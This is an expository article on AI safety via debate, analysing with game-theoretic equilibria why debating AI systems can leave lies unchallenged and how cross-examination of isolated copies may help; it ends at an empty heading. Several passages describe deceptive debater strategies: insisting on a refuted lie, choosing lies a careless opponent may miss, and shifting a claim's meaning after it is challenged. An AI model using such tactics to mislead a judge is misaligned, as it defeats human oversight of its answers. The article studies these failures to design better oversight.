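# Unchallenged lies in multi-round AI debate: subgame-perfect implementation and its limits

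## Debate as a game: claims, challenges and moves that are never played

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for human supervisors to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is based on the idea that a person who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to judge an objection to it, or an objection to that objection, once the dispute is small enough.

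In such a debate, neither the judge nor the opponent examines most claims, and most of what the debaters were prepared to say never comes up. A debate can therefore reach the right verdict and still contain false claims. Whether better rules can prevent this is largely a question for game theory. Economists faced a similar problem with devices such as the Moore–Repullo mechanism, where the threat of a challenge alone has to keep people truthful.

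### How a debate runs

A debate protocol specifies who speaks when, what a debater may challenge, what the judge checks and who gets the reward. In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so they may give the same answer.

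Irving and colleagues show how a weak judge can settle a huge question this way, using the example of counting the primes up to some enormous number. Alice gives a figure for the whole range and another for its lower half, and subtraction gives the figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After n halvings, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract. Splitting a claim into sub-claims whose answers together settle it is called decomposition, and the final test is called the judge's check.

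*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary work. One AI system writes a large pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the coder said. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the documented one. A human who has not read the pull request or the rest of the trace can then look up the version, and whichever debater was right about it gets the reward.

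Beth Barnes, who has run debate experiments with human debaters, described debate on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety research, as one debater holding a tree of claims while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. This inference depends entirely on the second debater finding any flaw that exists, so it fails when an argument has a flaw that neither side can find.

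*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the minimum number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. It proves that log(s) + 3 bits suffice for a question that a circuit of s logic gates can compute. With logarithms to base 2, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This means less work for human overseers, but it also means that a judge can reach a correct verdict while ignoring nearly everything in the transcript.

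The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They regard this as an empirical matter in any given setting. If it holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria of the game both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### Strategies and equilibria

A game tree shows every way a game could go. Each node is a point where a player moves, each branch is a possible move, and each endpoint gives the players' payoffs. A player's strategy specifies a move for every node where that player might have to act, including nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

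For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debater as a function that takes the question and everything said so far and returns the next message. The function specifies a message for every possible transcript, but any actual debate uses only a few of these messages. If the debater is a language model, one can give it a transcript that never occurred and see what it would have said.

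A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, illustrates the concept's main weakness with a game from the economist Reinhard Selten. Player 1 chooses Up or Down. Up ends the game and gives each player 2. After Down, player 2 chooses Left, which gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or Right, which gives both players 0.

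Down followed by Left is a Nash equilibrium. Up, combined with a plan to answer Down with Right, is another. In this second equilibrium, player 2 threatens a move that would hurt both players, and player 1 plays Up to avoid it. The threat doesn't lower player 2's payoff because player 2 never has to carry it out. Player 2's node is off-path, meaning that equilibrium play never reaches it. Changing the plan at such a node changes nobody's payoff, so the Nash condition doesn't restrict what player 2 plans to do there.

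Subgame-perfect equilibrium closes this gap. A subgame is a self-contained part of the game, consisting of a node and everything that follows it. In *Subgame Perfection*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In Selten's game, the part after Down is a subgame in which player 2 does better by playing Left. This rules out the threat to play Right, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is Down followed by Left.

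Subgame perfection makes behaviour easier to predict but doesn't guarantee that it is truthful. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a model in which debaters slightly prefer to mislead the human. In subgame-perfect equilibrium, they all answer correctly if their number is even and all answer wrongly if it is odd.

Some games hide information, and there subgames can run out. Take another of Slantchev's examples, with its moves relabelled. Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of 1 and 3, or continue by choosing A or B. Player 2 then learns that the game has continued but not which of the two moves player 1 made:

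| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| after A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| after B | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Stopping, backed by player 2's plan to play Right, is a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 does not know which node the game has reached, so no self-contained part of the game begins at player 2's move, and the equilibrium is trivially subgame-perfect. Yet if player 2 has to move and puts probability p on A, Left is worth 2 − p and Right is worth 1 − p, so Right is the worse move for every p.

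Sequential equilibrium, introduced in Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), catches cases like this. It requires every move to be optimal for the rest of the game, given the mover's beliefs about how play got there. Bayes' rule cannot supply those beliefs off the equilibrium path, because it cannot update on an event of probability zero. The solution, summarised in Kreps and Ramey's *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), is to start from strategies that give every move positive probability, compute the resulting beliefs, and take their limit as the strategies approach the equilibrium ones. In effect, players explain an unexpected move as a small mistake. Debate needs sequential equilibrium whenever the debaters write simultaneously, a variant that Irving and colleagues already had in mind.

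### Claims never spoken and claims never tested

Two sorts of false claim can escape the judge, and a toy debate shows both. The question is how many primes there are up to 20. The true answer is eight, with four in each half of the range. Alice names a total and then a figure for each half, and the two figures must add up to her total. Bob picks a half and the judge counts the primes in it. Alice wins if her figure for that half is right. Leaving out all but one way of splitting each total, the tree looks like this:

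```
Alice names a total
├── 8, then halves of 4 and 4
│     ├── Bob picks 1–10:   judge counts 4, Alice wins
│     └── Bob picks 11–20:  judge counts 4, Alice wins
└── 9, then halves of 3 and 6
      ├── Bob picks 1–10:   judge counts 4, Bob wins
      └── Bob picks 11–20:  judge counts 4, Bob wins
```

Suppose Alice's strategy is to say "eight" and then "four and four". A strategy is a complete plan, so hers also specifies that if she had said "nine", she would then say "three and six". Because she never says "nine", she never makes the false claim that there are six primes between 11 and 20, and she isn't penalized for it. A claim that a debater's strategy would make at an off-path point is called an unreached claim.

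Now suppose Alice does say nine, perhaps because it is still trying out bad moves in training, and then says three and six. Bob picks the lower half, the judge counts four primes there, and Bob wins, which is the correct verdict. But this time Alice has told the judge that there are six primes between 11 and 20. The same false sentence is now an unchecked claim, because a debater actually made it and nobody tested whether it was true. Unchecked claims can also be true. When Alice says four and four and Bob picks the lower half, Alice's figure for the upper half is an unchecked claim too.

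An unchecked claim is in the transcript, so a more diligent judge or a second opponent could still check it. Because an unreached claim leaves no trace in any transcript, finding it requires examining the debater itself or putting the debater in the position that play avoided.

In the first experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, a liar did much better when its claims in unplayed branches of the game tree were not fixed. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, a simple image classifier. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. In one version, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so its false story could differ from one branch to the next. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games against a liar that had committed to a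 digit and 74.4% against one that had not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. This was a toy setting, and the debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves.

"AI safety via debate" gives a more reassuring example of unchecked claims. It describes a website where human debaters argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel per debate. Alice can describe a pixel's colour in words. If she is lying, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so when he chooses not to, he concedes that she is right and her unchecked claim becomes credible.

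Exposing a lie this way works for one claim at a time. If Alice lies about two pixels, Bob can expose only one of the lies, which is enough for him to win. Irving and colleagues apply the same rule to debate in general, so a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. A debate needs this rule to follow a single line down the tree, but the rule also leaves the winner with no reason to challenge the opponent's other lies.

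### What counts as success

How much this matters depends on what one wants from a debate. The least demanding goal is that *some* equilibrium gives the right verdict. That is useful but may not be enough, because a game can have several equilibria with different outcomes, as Selten's does, and training might settle into the wrong one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a stricter standard in the prover-estimator paper, under which a protocol succeeds if *every* equilibrium leads the answering debater to the right answer on almost all questions. Economists call the corresponding property full implementation. Under some conditions on how the problem decomposes, they prove a version of this for Stackelberg equilibria, in which one debater commits to a strategy first and the other replies as well as it can. The guarantee covers only the answer to the question in dispute, not each sentence offered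 in support.

That may be enough for the use Irving and colleagues first described. They point out that once training is over, the debaters can stop after stating their opening answers. If people only use the answer, a false sub-claim that never affected it does little direct harm.

The most demanding goal is that the debaters' statements be honest throughout. Some researchers have taken it to follow from the original proposal. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, read the hypothesis about refuting lies, combined with a restriction on how the judge behaves, as implying that optimal debaters should never lie. (They add that their own human debaters were strong but not optimal, and sometimes simply misread the story under discussion.)

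Anyone who reuses individual statements needs this third goal. Suppose a developer trains another model on statements from finished debates and labels every statement that no one refuted as true. The false claim in the toy debate, "six primes between 11 and 20", would be labelled true, even though the verdict was right. A developer who reuses the debater itself has a similar problem, because the questions it gets in deployment may resemble positions that its own debates never reached.

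Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) plan for that kind of reuse in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines the argument a company might make that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use internally. One copy of the agent advises developers. Another works alone in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers will build on many of the individual statements in that paper. The sketch tolerates a small rate of error but requires both debaters to be honest in the game's global equilibrium.

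Buhl and colleagues then specify that this requirement means no dishonest answer would earn a debater a higher reward. This still allows lies that earn exactly as much as the truth, such as Alice's "three and six". Once she has said nine, every way of splitting the total contains a false figure that Bob can pick, so she loses whatever she says.

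## Which lies survive in equilibrium between perfect debaters

A debate can fail because the debaters miss things or because the judge gets the final check wrong. To isolate the effect of the rules, assume that both debaters can solve every sub-problem and that the judge's check is exact. Every Nash equilibrium of a simple debate then gives the right verdict. But neither subgame-perfect nor sequential equilibrium requires the losing debater to tell the truth, and trembling-hand perfection, a stricter concept, can favour lying.

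### Why the verdict is right in every Nash equilibrium

In the prime-counting debate over a range of 2ⁿ numbers, Alice gets 1 if the judge's final test confirms her figure and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 1 exactly when she gets 0.

Alice can guarantee a win by telling the truth. If all her figures are true, the judge will confirm whichever one Bob's picks lead to. If her total is false, Bob can guarantee a win, because every split of a false figure contains a false part, and he can keep picking false parts until the judge tests one.

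In any Nash equilibrium, Alice wins with probability 1, since otherwise she would gain by switching to the truth. Bob therefore wins with probability 0. If Alice named a false total with probability q > 0, Bob could win with probability at least q by picking a false figure whenever the total was false. He would then gain by changing his strategy, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Alice therefore always names the true total.

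The same reasoning covers the figures for the halves. If Alice gave a false one with positive probability, Bob could pick it and win. In equilibrium play, then, Alice says nothing false that Bob could have challenged. (If the rules let her add remarks that Bob cannot challenge, the proof doesn't cover those.)

The verdict doesn't need subgame perfection. In Selten's game, one player got its way by threatening a move that would have hurt both players. Such threats cannot work in a win-or-lose game, because any move that is bad for Bob is good for Alice. If Bob planned to respond to a false total by picking a true figure, Alice would have no reason to avoid naming a false total.

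Subgame perfection changes what the debaters plan for positions they never reach. Suppose Alice always names the true total, and Bob plans to pick halves at random after a false one. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Alice already wins every time and Bob never carries out his plan. Subgame perfection excludes it, because after a false total Bob would do better to pick a half with a false figure. It also restricts Alice in positions she can still win. Suppose she falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20, four in the lower half and five in the upper, and Bob carelessly picks the lower half, where four is correct. If the debate continues to smaller ranges, subgame perfection requires Alice to split the four truthfully, because the truth now wins.

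Honesty is also a dominant strategy for Alice in this game, since it wins whatever Bob does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves something similar for a more elaborate protocol, in which an honest Alice beats every Bob if the original claim is correct, and an honest Bob beats every Alice with overwhelming probability if it is incorrect. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees less. Bob has a winning strategy against each dishonest strategy Alice might use, but his may depend on hers in complicated ways. Both guarantees ensure that the debater who is right can win, but they don't restrict what the other debater says.

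### When the truth cannot win

The proof assumes that an honest Alice can win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses debates in which an honest debater sometimes can't win, even though nobody says anything false. In its model, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole list. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them on the revealed features to reach an estimate. Each debater gains by giving an answer closer to that estimate than the opponent's.

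Kovařík and Carey leave lies about features out of the model. They reason that telling a lie is sub-optimal if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test and penalize it. They call a debate truth-promoting if its outcome is right in every Nash equilibrium.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. With one more feature, it may not be. Suppose the relevant features are N + 1 fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Until every flip is revealed, the judge considers odd and even equally likely. Neither debater can reveal every flip alone, so either can keep the judge's estimate at one half by refusing to reveal any. The only optimal answer is then one half, which is off by one half however the coins landed. If the question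 is instead whether N + 1 features all have the value 1, the error can reach 1, the largest possible.

True statements can also use up the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with an unlikely problem, which would make the answer 0, and an equally unlikely fix. When both exist, the dishonest debater reveals the problem, and the judge's estimate drops to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. With enough such pairs, the honest debater runs out of turns.

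The order of speaking can also matter. The optimal answers in these debates form an interval between the judge's final estimates under the two possible speaking orders. When a coin toss decides the order, every answer in the interval does equally well on average, so equilibrium doesn't single out the true one. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, each newly revealed feature swings the judge from confidence in one answer to confidence in the opposite one, and the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If swapping the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, they suggest taking that as a warning sign that the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

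The coin-flip debate would be shorter if debaters could make claims about many features at once. Alice could say whether each half of the flips contains an odd number of ones, and Bob could pick which half to split next. About a million flips would then take 20 splits, whereas in the original model each debater would need about a million turns. Kovařík and Carey list such high-level claims among the likely improvements to their model. But a claim about half a million unrevealed flips can be false, so allowing these claims makes lying possible again.

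### What a losing debater has to lose

Kovařík and Carey's argument that a testable lie is sub-optimal assumes that the liar could have done better by telling the truth. This assumption is false for a debater who is going to lose anyway.

Such positions come up in ordinary equilibrium play. When Alice names the true number of primes, Bob has no winning reply. In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, he has to say which half of the range Alice is lying about, and she isn't lying about either. He can resign, or he can call a true figure false and lose when the judge checks. Both options give him 0, so equilibrium allows both. The false accusation can therefore occur on the equilibrium path, in a debate that is actually played.

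If a protocol assigns the debaters opposite sides, one of them is always in this position. Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debaters can settle any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. In the game behind this theorem, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no. If the true answer is no, Alice loses to an optimal Bob whatever she says, and the theorem puts no condition on her statements. Irving and colleagues intend debaters to choose their own answers, so that nobody has to lie. For their cat-or-dog website, however, they recommend assigning sides at random, because human players might otherwise both choose to be honest.

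In a smaller game that isolates the problem, Alice has claimed that there are six primes between 11 and 20, and Bob has challenged the claim. Alice can admit that it is wrong or insist on it. If she insists, Bob can drop the challenge or press it. If he presses it, the judge counts the primes.

```
Bob challenges Alice's "six"
├── Alice admits:               Alice 0, Bob 1
└── Alice insists
      ├── Bob presses:          Alice 0, Bob 1
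      └── Bob drops:            Alice 1, Bob 0
```

If Alice insists, Bob gets 1 by pressing and 0 by dropping, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium he presses. Alice then gets 0 whether she admits or insists. She may always admit, always insist, or mix the two in any proportion, and each of these choices forms a subgame-perfect equilibrium together with Bob's plan to press. The equilibrium conditions guarantee that Bob would expose the lie, but they don't give Alice a reason to stop telling it. (This example, like the variations on it below, follows directly from the definitions of the equilibrium concepts. It is not a published result about debate.)

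### When hidden moves make a difference

Sequential equilibrium doesn't make Alice any more honest either. Kreps and Wilson added conditions on what players believe about hidden moves, but the admit-or-insist game has none, so sequential equilibrium allows exactly the same strategies as subgame perfection. This holds for any debate in which the debaters take turns, see everything the other has said and know all the relevant facts.

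The two concepts differ in a debate version of Slantchev's game with the hidden move. Suppose Alice can either submit the true total, eight, and win outright, or submit "nine" with a sealed split of four and five or five and four. Bob sees the nine but not the split. He can pick a half for the judge to count, or accept the total and lose.

Suppose Alice reports the true total and Bob plans not to challenge a nine if he ever sees one. As in Slantchev's game, subgame perfection permits this plan but sequential equilibrium excludes it. Not challenging never wins, whereas choosing between the two halves by coin toss would win half the time, whatever Bob believes about the split.

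The verdict is right even without this refinement. If Alice handed in a nine with probability q, Bob could win with probability q/2 by tossing a coin, and a Nash equilibrium leaves him no such improvement. So the proof for the verdict only needs Bob to have a reply with a positive chance of winning against every false answer, rather than a certain win.

Simultaneous writing alone doesn't make sequential equilibrium differ from subgame perfection. Suppose both debaters write at the same time in every round and then read each other's messages. Each round then begins a subgame in which both debaters are certain to write something, so what Bob should believe about Alice's current message follows from her strategy, even in rounds that equilibrium play never reaches. The two concepts can differ when messages stay hidden for longer, when one debater can end the debate before the other's move, as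 in the example with the nine, or when a debater has private information about the facts. Irving and colleagues also note that a model's limited capacity can make a game of open information act like one of hidden information.

### Why small mistakes favour the lie

Perfect debaters never make mistakes, but game theorists often test an equilibrium by asking what would happen if players occasionally did. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, acknowledged that his earlier definition, now called subgame perfection, had not removed every difficulty with the unreached parts of a game, and introduced what is now called trembling-hand perfection. This concept is defined using versions of the game in which every player must play every available move with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand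 perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these versions as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

In the admit-or-insist game, let e be the probability that Bob drops the challenge by mistake. Alice wins with probability e if she insists and with probability 0 if she admits. Insisting is better for any e above 0, so in the error-prone game she insists as often as the rules allow. As the error probabilities approach 0, her strategy approaches insisting every time. Therefore, in the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, Alice insists on the lie and Bob presses.

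Once Alice is in the lost position, insisting on her lie is never worse than admitting it, and it is better if Bob drops the challenge, so lying is her dominant strategy there. Honesty is still dominant in the debate as a whole, because Alice can guarantee a win by opening with the truth, even if her strategy also includes defending any lie she might have told.

Mistakes also affect which lie a losing debater prefers. If Alice splits her false total of nine into three and six, Bob wins by picking either half. If she splits it into four and five, a careless Bob might pick the lower half and lose. The two splits are equally bad for her if Bob never makes mistakes, but the second is better if he might, so trembling-hand perfection excludes "three and six". Alice tells fewer falsehoods with the second split in order to give Bob less to find.

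Bob's errors can add up in a long debate. Suppose Alice puts the whole error into one half at every split, and Bob picks the wrong half with probability e each time. After a single wrong pick, Alice is defending a true figure and can win by being honest from then on. Over n splits, she escapes with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 splits and an error rate of 1%. Alice still has no reason to open with a false total, since the true one wins with certainty. But a debater assigned to the false side by the protocol would have good reason to use this strategy.

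Alice prefers to insist only because she gets no reward for admitting. She would admit if the reward for doing so were larger than e, but rewarding debaters for admitting also changes their incentives earlier in the game.

### Does every argument have a convincing rebuttal?

In the prime-counting debate, a true figure splits into true figures, a false one always contains a false part, and the splitting ends at something the judge can test. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah formulated a general assumption of this kind, called weak factored cognition. It holds if every question with a correct answer has a tree of sub-questions in which a human can verify the answers at the bottom, and can verify every other answer given the ones directly below it. The human must also never accept a wrong answer based on correct sub-answers.

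In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, tried to justify debate without this assumption, for a more fallible judge. In the comments he gave the deliberately absurd example of a person choosing a travelling salesman's route who approves any route the AI calls "peaceful", without checking the distance. Demski assumed that people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough. Every bad argument then has an explanation of what is wrong with it, and so does every bad explanation.

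Demski's debate is not zero-sum. The judge assesses each statement as it comes. A debater who seems to have decisively refuted the last argument gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0. The points accumulate, and after each turn the debate ends with some probability p.

Demski chose the larger penalty so that a beaten debater would concede. Such a debater may still have a false but convincing rebuttal, which the opponent will refute if the debate continues. If the penalty for being refuted were only 1 point, the rebuttal would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. In the admit-or-insist game, similar scoring would lead Alice to admit her mistake, as long as Bob exposed her more than half the time.

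Shah objected that the penalty could silence honest debaters too. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob can refute it for 1 point, but if Alice then finds a convincing false rebuttal, he loses 2. If she is more likely than not to find one, Bob does better to concede at once, and the lie stands. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". His essay had already quoted a related warning from Kovařík that a debater may prefer to keep quiet about a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, if pointing it out might confuse the judge and make both debaters lose.

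Shah also doubted that the new scoring was necessary, because ordinary win-or-lose debate already has an honest equilibrium under Demski's assumption about rebuttals. The strength of that equilibrium depends on whether arguments end. If they always do, and the debate is long enough, an honest debater eventually makes a point that has no convincing rebuttal. Honesty then always wins and is the only equilibrium. If every argument, even a true one, has a convincing rebuttal, dishonest play is also an equilibrium. Between these extremes, Shah expected debaters to benefit from honesty in most cases, though a debater could sometimes switch to a dishonest strategy and do equally well.

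Demski gave an example of an argument that doesn't end. One debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into simple steps. The other says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and the answer must be one less than that. If someone questions 2 + 3, the same debater can appeal to 2 + 4 being 7, and so on. Each step is valid if the next claim is true, but the argument never reaches anything the judge can check. The dishonest debater also avoids saying which of the opponent's steps is wrong. Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack specific claims in the other's argument. If the dishonest side could still steer the debate into its own endless argument, he suggested following both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the resources.

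Demski worried that, under win-or-lose scoring, a losing debater would keep producing rebuttals in the hope of having the last word, since that might give even odds of winning instead of a certain loss. He eventually accepted that in one equilibrium the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes. But he called it extremely weak, because the second debater would be equally happy to lie and start an exchange that ends in a tie on average. Shah answered that the first debater always wins such an exchange if honest claims never have convincing false rebuttals.

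Shah's answer is correct about who wins, but the second debater still has no reason to concede. If the first debater always wins, the second loses whether it concedes or lies, just as Bob does when Alice names the right number of primes.

Shah's most general point was that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the structure of the game would let the debaters tell true arguments from false ones. Demski accepted this for sufficiently smart players and added a note to his essay conceding that it gives little reason to prefer his scoring. Shah in turn gave up the claim that Demski's assumptions imply weak factored cognition.

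They still differed over what to assume about human judges. Shah thought debate needs at least some true arguments that have no convincing rebuttal. Demski preferred to assume that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing rebuttal to anything, and to hope that false rebuttals are harder to find during training. Shah's condition holds by construction in the prime-counting debate, because a debater who gives a true figure and splits it truthfully leaves the opponent nothing false to pick. Whether it holds for people judging arguments in ordinary language is an empirical question, and neither offered data.

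Demski also considered how an honest equilibrium would fare if a few debaters lied whenever they would otherwise have to concede, and were honest the rest of the time. These debaters do exactly as well as honest ones against opponents who can refute every lie, and better against opponents who occasionally miss a refutation.

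## Cross-examination by questioning isolated copies

The proof that perfect debaters reach the right verdict assumes that a claim means the same thing before and after someone challenges it, but in ordinary language the meaning often changes. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on physics questions and found that the dishonest side could wait to see which part of its argument was attacked before deciding what it had meant. As a remedy, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, proposed cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent that have not seen the later part of the debate.

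### A claim that changes its meaning

In one of their examples, expanded slightly here, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her total with "three primes between 0 and 5" and "two primes between 5 and 10", without saying which range includes 5.

| Where the 5 counts | Three in the lower range | Two in the upper range | Do the figures support the total? |
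|---|---|---|---|
| in both ranges | true | true | no, 5 counts twice |
| in the lower range only | true | false | yes |
| in the upper range only | false | true | yes |

Alice's argument fails on every reading, but at a different step in each. If Bob disputes the upper figure, Alice says the 5 counts in the upper range. If he disputes the addition, she says the 5 counts only in the lower range. As long as she hears the challenge before she has to say which reading she means, she can defend whichever step Bob attacks.

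Bob could ask what "between" means before choosing his challenge, and in this example that would be enough. In a longer argument, each clarification introduces new words that need clarifying, and the judge can read only a limited amount. Barnes and colleagues, for example, limited each debater to 250 characters per argument.

The problem came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement would increase, so water would spill. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge,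 but this didn't work reliably.

### What the copy has seen

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues settled on, a debater can ask a question instead of making an argument. The question can be at most 200 characters long and must be about something the opponent wrote earlier. The answer comes from a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text, so it has no information about the later challenge. The questioner can repeat the question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

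The rules set no automatic penalty for contradictory answers. A debater has to show the contradiction to the judge, who decides how much it matters. Judges are instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater should lose the whole debate if there is compelling evidence that they lied.

In the primes example, Bob asks a copy of Alice, taken just after she gave the two figures, what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy says it means above 5 and up to 10. Bob then challenges the upper figure and wins, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had counted 5 in both ranges, he would have challenged the addition instead. If Alice changes her definition later, he can quote the copy against her.

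Alice's strategy always included what she would say about the 5 before hearing any challenge. In an ordinary debate, this could easily have stayed an unreached claim because nobody asked her at that point. Cross-examination lets Bob go back and ask a copy of Alice from that point. The copy cannot tell which part of the argument Bob will attack, so its answer can't depend on that. Alice therefore has to answer from a plan fixed when she made the argument. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the uncommitted liar benefited from being free to adapt to its opponent.

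The copy might also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues reply that Alice should be unable to rely on the claim later, because Bob can show the judge that she wouldn't commit to it. They concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Unlike a question to an isolated copy, an ordinary follow-up question goes to the Alice who has heard the challenge. Asking her repeatedly adds little if she remembers her earlier answers. A fresh copy isn't isolated either if it is given a summary of the debate that reveals what Bob attacked. Isolation is easy with language models because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes, one can query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

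Later proposals vary the procedure. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Bob can question a copy of Alice from two moves back, and the debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true. The answer then carries over into the main debate. (Prover-estimator debate borrows a piece of the idea, a final query without the debate's context.)

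Some papers use "cross-examination" more loosely. In their study of how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term when Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a wrong one. No isolated copy answers questions in that protocol. Bob can test claims that Alice has already made, whereas questioning a copy can bring out claims she has not yet made.

### Separated provers

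Detectives question suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason, and complexity theory has a mathematical version of this. A single powerful prover can convince a fast verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, the class that ordinary debate can also settle. With two provers who cannot communicate during questioning, the class grows to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. Such a proof may be far too long for the verifier to read, but the verifier can ask the two provers about overlapping parts of it and compare their answers. (NEXP contains all of PSPACE. Most researchers believe that it is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.)

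Cross-examination extends debate in the same way. Barnes and colleagues explain that ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a computer can solve the whole game by trying moves and backtracking, using no more memory than the transcript takes up. They report that cross-examination lets debate solve problems in NEXP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them with this result in the 2023 paper but note that it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

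The argument concerns a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose states are too large for the judge to read. Alice falsely claims that it ends in a certain state. In an ordinary debate, she would describe the state at the halfway point, Bob would pick a half, and so on, as with the primes. But she can only describe such large states vaguely. After a couple of rounds, each half may be valid under exponentially many ways of filling in the details, even if none makes both halves valid. Bob then can't identify the wrong half by asking any feasible number of questions.

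Suppose Bob can ask a copy of Alice, taken at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. Suppose also that for each bit there is one answer that the copy gives more than half the time. These answers form a complete false history of the computation, made up almost entirely of unreached claims. Bob knows how Alice would answer, so he can find a step where the history breaks the machine's rules and steer the debate there. The judge then only needs to check the few bits involved in that step.

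If Alice changes one of those bits at the last moment to make the step look valid, Bob asks the early copy about that bit again. In ten attempts, he will get the copy's usual answer at least once with a probability above 99.9%, and that answer contradicts Alice's new claim.

This requires Bob to search an exponentially long history and know in advance how Alice would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify the second assumption by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. That doesn't quite follow, because two copies of a model can spend their computing time on different things.

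When honest debaters are limited to polynomial time, the theorems in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover only computations that a person could have checked by reading a full transcript of polynomial length. In the version without randomness, Bob points to a wrong step, so the protocol doesn't need isolated copies.

The debaters need the copies when the computation involves chance and they have to generate a random number that neither can rig. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If one copy chooses at random and the other has not seen its choice, the result is random whatever the other does. A copy that had seen the first number could choose its own to produce any result, much as Alice chose her definition of "between" to suit Bob's challenge.

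### Are the copies one player or several?

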